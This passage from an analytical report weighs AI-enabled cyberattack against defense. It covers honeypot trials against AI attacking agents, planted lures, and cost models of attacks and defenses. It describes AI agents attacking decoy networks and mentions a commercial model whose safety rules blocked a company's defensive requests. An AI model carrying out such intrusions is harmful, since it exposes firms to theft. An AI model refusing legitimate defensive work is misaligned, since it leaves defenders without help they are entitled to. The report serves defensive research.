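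A test with AI agents can include all four conditions cheaply. The last condition is the most important because it estimates what the defense will be worth after attackers have studied it, and the schedule for replacing decoys depends on that estimate. The test should not be limited to decoys at their factory settings. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypots and language models, cites research that found more than 19,000 such decoys on the internet.

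### What to measure

Bridges and colleagues sort the measures used for honeypots into believability, fidelity (how closely the decoy behaves like the real thing), cost to the attacker and cost to the defender. They also describe a "data desert" between two kinds of data. Most field data come from simple scripts, for which an elaborate decoy is a waste. Most other data come from small tests with skilled people, who can see through decoys that a language model runs. Few studies cover attackers that fall between the two, as AI agents do.

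A believable decoy is meant to protect the real network, so the main measures should be whether the attacker reaches the objective, how many real machines it touches first, and how long detection takes.

Average time to detection can mislead because it leaves out intruders who are never detected. Suppose plan A catches nine of ten intruders after 5 minutes each and misses the tenth, while plan B catches all ten after 8 minutes each. Plan A has the better average. But if an intruder needs 15 minutes to copy the data, plan A loses the data once and plan B never does. If an intruder needs 6 minutes, plan A still loses it once, but plan B loses it all ten times. A report should therefore give the share of all intruders, including undetected ones, who were caught before they reached the objective, and the share caught within each of several time limits.

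Experimenters can measure the resources an attacker uses by adding up model fees, time and the number of actions. *Honeyval* (2026) divides the attacking agent's running cost by that of a honeypot run by a language model, and finds that the honeypot was cheaper in most pairings. Most agents also made many more requests to these honeypots than to a simple rule-based one. Longer sessions help a defender study attackers, but they protect the real network only if the agent would otherwise have spent that effort attacking it. A trial can check this by counting actions against real systems in each version.

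### Gaps in the existing tests

None of the studies below has every part of this protocol, and plain blocking is the part they most often leave out.

| Study | What it compared | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS field tests | High-risk and low-risk areas | Areas chosen by experienced rangers; poaching prevented |
| Tularosa study | Decoys and warnings, in all four combinations | Live defenders; plain blocking; attacks longer than a day |
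| UK trials | Nothing described | Comparison group; outcome measures |
| Palisade Research | Nothing | A way to count agents that ignore the planted text |
| Questionnaire for AI models | Models and people | A live network; any penalty for being caught |
| Tracebit's October test | Ordinary decoys, with and without lures | Anyone answering alarms; plain blocking; a tester with no product to sell |
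| Roh and colleagues | No defense and two versions of their own | Plain blocking; repeated runs; realistic customers |
| AgentSnare | No defense and three other defenses | Plain blocking; attackers with no limit on actions |
| Ghifiardi's experiment | A leaked key, a closed leak and a fake key | Capable attackers; more than one service |

Ghifiardi's experiment is the smallest of the nine, but it is the only one that compared a decoy with an ordinary repair, and the repair prevented as many thefts. Larger studies may find the same for other weaknesses a firm already knows about. The fairest test of a decoy therefore uses a weakness the firm does not know about. An outside tester can plant one at random in the copied network and keep its location from the people who place the decoys.

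A small firm can begin with a much simpler test. It can put identical honeytokens on systems its attacker model rates as likely targets and on systems it rates as unlikely ones, hide the ratings from its staff, and have a few different AI agents attack a copy of the network. If the agents touch the honeytokens in both groups equally often, the model does not predict where attackers go, and the firm should fix the model before spending money on a plan that depends on it.

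## What the models imply for the balance between attack and defense

A firm can learn from a field test whether its own plan works, but not whether defenders in general will gain or lose as both sides adopt AI. Researchers discuss that question in terms of the offense-defense balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses to mean the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. When the balance shifts toward attackers, harm becomes more likely or more severe.

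Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns against looking for a single answer, because people use "balance" to refer to how tempting it is to attack, what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, and how much inconvenience defense causes. These measures can move in opposite directions. A firm that disconnects its most important computers from the internet suffers less damage but more inconvenience. Spending is a particularly weak measure, because cost estimates for an offensive operation vary by a factor of a million.

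### When both sides invest more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their investment. It measures the balance by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment the attacker needs for a given level of success. The higher this ratio, the easier it is to attack.

In their model of software flaws, a system has *N* flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have

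A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable ones. The last column of the table changes the model so that the defender manages to fix only 80 percent of what it finds.

| Flaws each side finds, of 100 | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 |
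| 100 | 0 | 20 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found so many that few are known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front line that larger armies fill.

They also give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. Fully protecting a point must stop attacks there, the defender must eventually be able to protect every point, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps before then, and the overall attack must fail unless it succeeds at one or more points. The firm's monitoring game meets these conditions. With one unit of monitoring, the firm loses 3.56 to a single attack and 10 to three simultaneous ones. With three units, it can watch all three machines and loses nothing.

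Better AI tools act like extra effort on both sides. They may also lead both sides to find more of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender. If a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 30, the attacker has 21 usable ones on average. If both sides use the same model and it leads them to the same 30, the attacker has none, provided the defender fixes them first.

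Fixing software flaws is the difficult part. The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, while real software changes constantly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the later stage, which favors defenders, arrives only for organizations that invest in defense. A software maker may find every flaw in its product, but a customer who never installs the updates remains as exposed as before.

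### The debate about AI

Most recent assessments expect AI to help attackers more in the short run. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that attackers can use AI to find a flaw, write an attack and trick a victim in fewer steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and change systems without breaking them, which takes time however fast the AI is. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

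The argument is strong for repairs but weaker for cutting off intruders. For example, Ghifiardi's decoy alarm blocked an intruder within a third of a second.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that computing costs can favor attackers. The best AI systems need a lot of computing power, so a defender may be unable to afford using them on every system, while an attacker can use them on a few. If a thorough AI test costs $50 per system, a firm with 1,000 systems pays $50,000 to test them all. An attacker can test 20 of them for $1,000, and if one system in 20 has a serious flaw, the attacker finds one on average. The defender's disadvantage shrinks when many firms use the same software, because its maker can test it once for all of them.

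CNAS also argues that failures harm attackers less than they harm defenders. In the campaign against 1,200 websites, about 92 percent of the attempts failed, at a cost of roughly $4 each. A firm would probably have to switch off software that wrongly locked out even 1 percent of its customers.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds that investing in defense encourages attackers to adapt. The more a defender relies on an AI detector, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it. Similarly, decoys can lose their effect as attackers study them.

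The best argument for defenders is that they control the network under attack. Lohn's list of their advantages includes being able to design the network, observe everything that happens in it and make an attacker get through several defenses. Decoys and obfuscation use the first advantage, and monitoring uses the second. In the longer term, the National Academies expect that AI could let defenders continuously search for flaws, fix them and watch for intruders, using knowledge of their own systems that attackers would struggle to match.

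Bono's model gives this advantage a mathematical form. Suppose a firm has *N* attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and a fixed capacity for analyzing signals from them. Let γ measure how much a warning on one surface helps detection on the others, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. Before either side has invested in AI, the effect of a little attacking AI divided by the effect of a little defensive AI is

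R = R₁ × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where *R*₁ is the value for a single surface. The defender's investment has the larger effect when *R* is below 1. If *R*₁ is 0.5 and the firm has 10 surfaces, *R* is 5 when each surface has its own separate detection, 2.6 when γ is 0.1, and 0.5 when γ is 1. The firm needs a γ above 0.44 to get *R* below 1. The model treats all surfaces as alike and leaves out what it costs to connect them, so the threshold is only illustrative.

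There is also disagreement about whether downloadable models help attackers or defenders more. Forlini reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees them as a source of widespread and possibly devastating cyberattacks. Others argue that defenders benefit more. When an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company first tried a commercial model, but the model's safety rules blocked its requests. It then defended itself with GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model. This is a good argument for giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, but a single case can't show which side gains more from downloadable models.

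The evidence from actual attacks is mixed. Martin notes that by September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A study by Collier, Hughes and Thomas, described in *The Sutton effect*, found that AI coding tools had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business. Most of the known ARTEX intrusions came to light after Martin's article, so the rise in attacks may only have been delayed.

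### What cheap attempts change

Most people used to escape attack even though many neglected basic security. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker who targets everybody has to make a profit on average, and many attacks that would work on some people cost too much to try on everybody.

One of their examples is a bank account protected by the name of its owner's dog. Suppose it costs $0.50 to find the name of one person's dog. An attacker who does this for a million people spends $500,000. If the names open 100 accounts and each yields $2,000, the attacker takes in $200,000, a net loss of $300,000. If an AI agent could find each name for $0.05, the same attack would cost $50,000 and make a $150,000 profit.

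In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley also distinguished attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each victim. An attacker using the second kind needs victims of above-average value. AI agents weaken this distinction because they can adapt an attack to each target without a person's help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes self-spreading programs that do this and predicts attacks on a wider range of targets.

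Suppose an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and yields *V* when it succeeds. It pays as long as *pV* is greater than *c*. If defenders stop a share *s* of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, attacking stops being profitable when

s ≥ 1 − c / (pV)

An attempt that succeeds 5 percent of the time and yields $1,000 is worth $50.

| Cost per attempt | Smallest yield worth attacking for | Share of successes defenders must stop if the yield is $1,000 |
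|---|---|---|
| $200 | $4,000 | None, because nobody tries |
| $25 | $500 | 50% |
| $5 | $100 | 90% |
| $0.50 | $10 | 99% |

The middle column shows why small firms are at greater risk than before. When an attempt costs $200, only victims worth more than $4,000 attract an attacker, but at $5 almost every business does. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that attacks with low success rates can be profitable when attackers attempt them on a massive scale.

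Two defenses that each stop 90 percent of attempts could together stop 99 percent, if they fail independently. But an attacker who pays $0.50 per attempt can keep trying. If the defenses cut the success rate of each attempt from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 4.9 percent chance of getting in, about the same as a single attempt against no defenses. Defenders therefore need a response that makes later attempts harder, such as canceling a stolen password after its first misuse.

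In the campaign against 1,200 websites, the attacker would have covered the model fees by making $50 per break-in. If break-ins yielded $1,000 on average, defenders would have had to cut the number of break-ins from about 100 to 5 to make the campaign unprofitable. Tracebit's lures raised the average model cost per objective to $31.10, far too little to deter an attacker who expects $1,000.

Defenders can also reduce what a break-in yields. Suppose a break-in yields $1,000 and 5 percent of attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth $50 on average. If turning the stolen access into money takes $600 of work, the attacker gains only $400 per break-in and an attempt is worth $20. An attempt that costs $25 is then no longer worth making. If an attempt costs $5, defenders can remove the profit by stopping 75 percent of the break-ins that would otherwise succeed, instead of 90 percent. Banks that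 delay suspicious transfers reduce the yield in this way, even if they don't detect the intrusions.

AI can make smaller targets profitable by lowering the cost of preparing an attack. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarizes a formula by Carlini and colleagues in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the attack. Attacking a program with 200 users worth $20 each can yield $4,000, which justifies $500 of AI work but not $10,000 of expert work. Little-known programs have therefore lost some of the protection that came from being unprofitable to attack.

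None of this constrains an attacker who doesn't need a profit. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attack on an AI service that many banks share. A criminal would usually prefer easier targets, but a government preparing to disrupt a rival's economy is almost indifferent to cost. Most past attacks came from criminals and did no lasting damage to the financial system, so they are poor evidence about the rare attack that could do such damage. For a firm that might interest a foreign government, the profit calculation applies only to the criminals among its attackers.

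### What each side spends

Decoys that use language models cost money to run, and *Honeyval* compared this cost with what attacking agents spend. Five inexpensive models each imitated 16 web services, and four AI agents attacked them, with a limit of $10 per run for each side. On average, the attacker spent 3.5 times as much as the decoy.

The average combines very different results for different attackers. Against the cheapest agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, three of the five honeypots cost more than the attack did, with ratios of attack cost to honeypot cost of 0.28, 0.55 and 0.79. The other two cost less than the attack, with ratios of 1.2 and 1.4. When the same kind of agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first three honeypots had ratios of 1.9 to 2.8. Attackers choose their models, so they can remove much of the defender's advantage by using a cheap one, although they give up some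 skill. In tests on real, vulnerable versions of the services, the Gemini 3 Flash agent succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 99 percent for Claude Code.

The ratio also matters less than the amounts, since a typical session cost less than $1, too little to deter an attacker who expects $50 from an attempt. A decoy costs the attacker more when the agent spends a full attempt on it. If an attempt costs $5 and every real machine has one identical-looking decoy, the attacker spends an average of $10 to reach a real machine, and the share of successes that defenders must stop to make attacks unprofitable falls from 90 to 80 percent.

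The Honeyval tests leave out the simple scripts that account for most visits to a public honeypot. If a language model had answered all 8.1 million attempts on Palisade Research's servers at a cent each, it would have cost $81,000. Ordinary software should therefore answer first and pass only the visitors that behave like agents to the language model.

The tests also include a small experiment on obfuscation, which withheld documentation that one agent normally received about the service it was attacking. The agent's costs rose by 55 percent when it had only the names of the service's functions and by 27 percent when it had no information at all, but its success rate stayed between 85 and 89 percent.

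Staff time still costs the defender more than any of these fees, so automation helps more by saving investigators' hours than by making decoys cheaper to run.

### Effects on other defenders

One firm's defenses can push attackers toward its neighbors. Suppose two identical firms each stand to lose $100,000, and an attacker has time for only one. Each faces an expected loss of $50,000. If one firm buys a $30,000 defense, the attacker chooses the other, so the buyer avoids its expected loss. If both buy it, the attacker is again equally likely to choose either, and each firm is $30,000 worse off than if neither had bought it. Each would still buy it, because a firm without it would lose the full $100,000 if the other had it.

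Bono argues that firms spend too much on defenses that only redirect attackers. The argument informally extends Bono's model and has not been proven for many competing defenders. It also assumes that attackers must choose between targets. When an attempt costs $4, an attacker can try two firms, so stopping the attack at one doesn't leave the other worse off. Displacement remains a problem when attackers' other resources are limited, such as the time a criminal has to follow up on break-ins.

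Shared warnings have the opposite effect, because one firm's information protects others. Suppose an attacker tries 1,200 firms one after another and each has a 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting the attempt. On average, 49 firms face an attempt before the first report. The remaining 1,150 or so would escape if they could all act on the warning immediately. If the campaign takes three weeks, a one-day delay in the warning would expose about 57 more firms. If the attacker tries all 1,200 within an hour, the warning helps almost nobody until the next campaign.

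A firm that warns others of an attack gains little from doing so, since it has already noticed the attack. Bono therefore expects firms to share too little information, as usually happens with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. Attackers' reliance on the same tools makes sharing more valuable, because a warning about how ARTEX behaves is useful against thousands of attackers who use it.

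Sharing signals helps less against an attack that arrives through a supplier. Bono notes that customers of a compromised supplier are exposed before they can detect anything, so shared signals can only help them limit what the intruder does next. The customers of ConnectWise, whose backup credentials Storm-0940 stole, were in this position.

Small organizations have the most to gain from shared defenses because many of the costs of defense don't depend on an organization's size. A $20,000-a-year alarm system costs $1 per employee at a company of 20,000, but $400 per employee at a company of 50. A service that a software maker or cloud provider builds into its products spreads the cost over all its customers. Attempts now cost so little that small firms are worth attacking, so these services protect many firms that attackers once ignored.

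### What the games prove and what they assume

Some of these conclusions hold whatever values the models' parameters take. When attempts get cheaper, defenders must always stop a larger share of those that would otherwise succeed. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's four conditions, growing investment always helps attackers first and defenders later. Bono proved that when a firm's surfaces fully share their signals, having more surfaces doesn't weaken its position in the formula above. But none of these results shows which side is ahead now, or how much investment it would take for defenders to catch up.

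That depends on a few quantities that researchers have barely measured. In the table, the first two rows assume attempts that cost about $4.

| Quantity to measure | Result that would favor defenders |
|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt at ordinary firms with defenses running | Below 0.4 percent, if a break-in yields $1,000 |
| Attacker's gain per break-in, after the cost of turning it into money | Below $50, if 8 percent of attempts succeed |
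| Share of known flaws that defenders fix before attackers use them | Above 91 percent, in the 100-flaw model |
| Time for other firms to act on a warning | Much shorter than the campaign |

If 91 percent of fixes are installed before the first attack, the attacker has fewer usable flaws after both sides have found all 100 than when each had found only 10. A software maker can measure this share by checking how many of its customers have installed an update when the first attack on the flaw appears.

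Researchers also need to separate the number of attacks from their success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines the growth in attacks as the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. If AI doubles the number of attackers and triples the attempts each makes, volume rises sixfold, and defenders have to stop five sixths of the attempts that would previously have succeeded to keep the number of break-ins constant. The paper also estimates that volume would fall for the most capable espionage groups, so total volume may be a poor guide to the most dangerous attackers.

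The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend. Firms and security companies could begin to address this by reporting failed attempts as well as break-ins. The campaign against 1,200 websites is especially useful for these calculations because researchers reported the number of targets and break-ins and the cost. Few public accounts of other campaigns include these figures.
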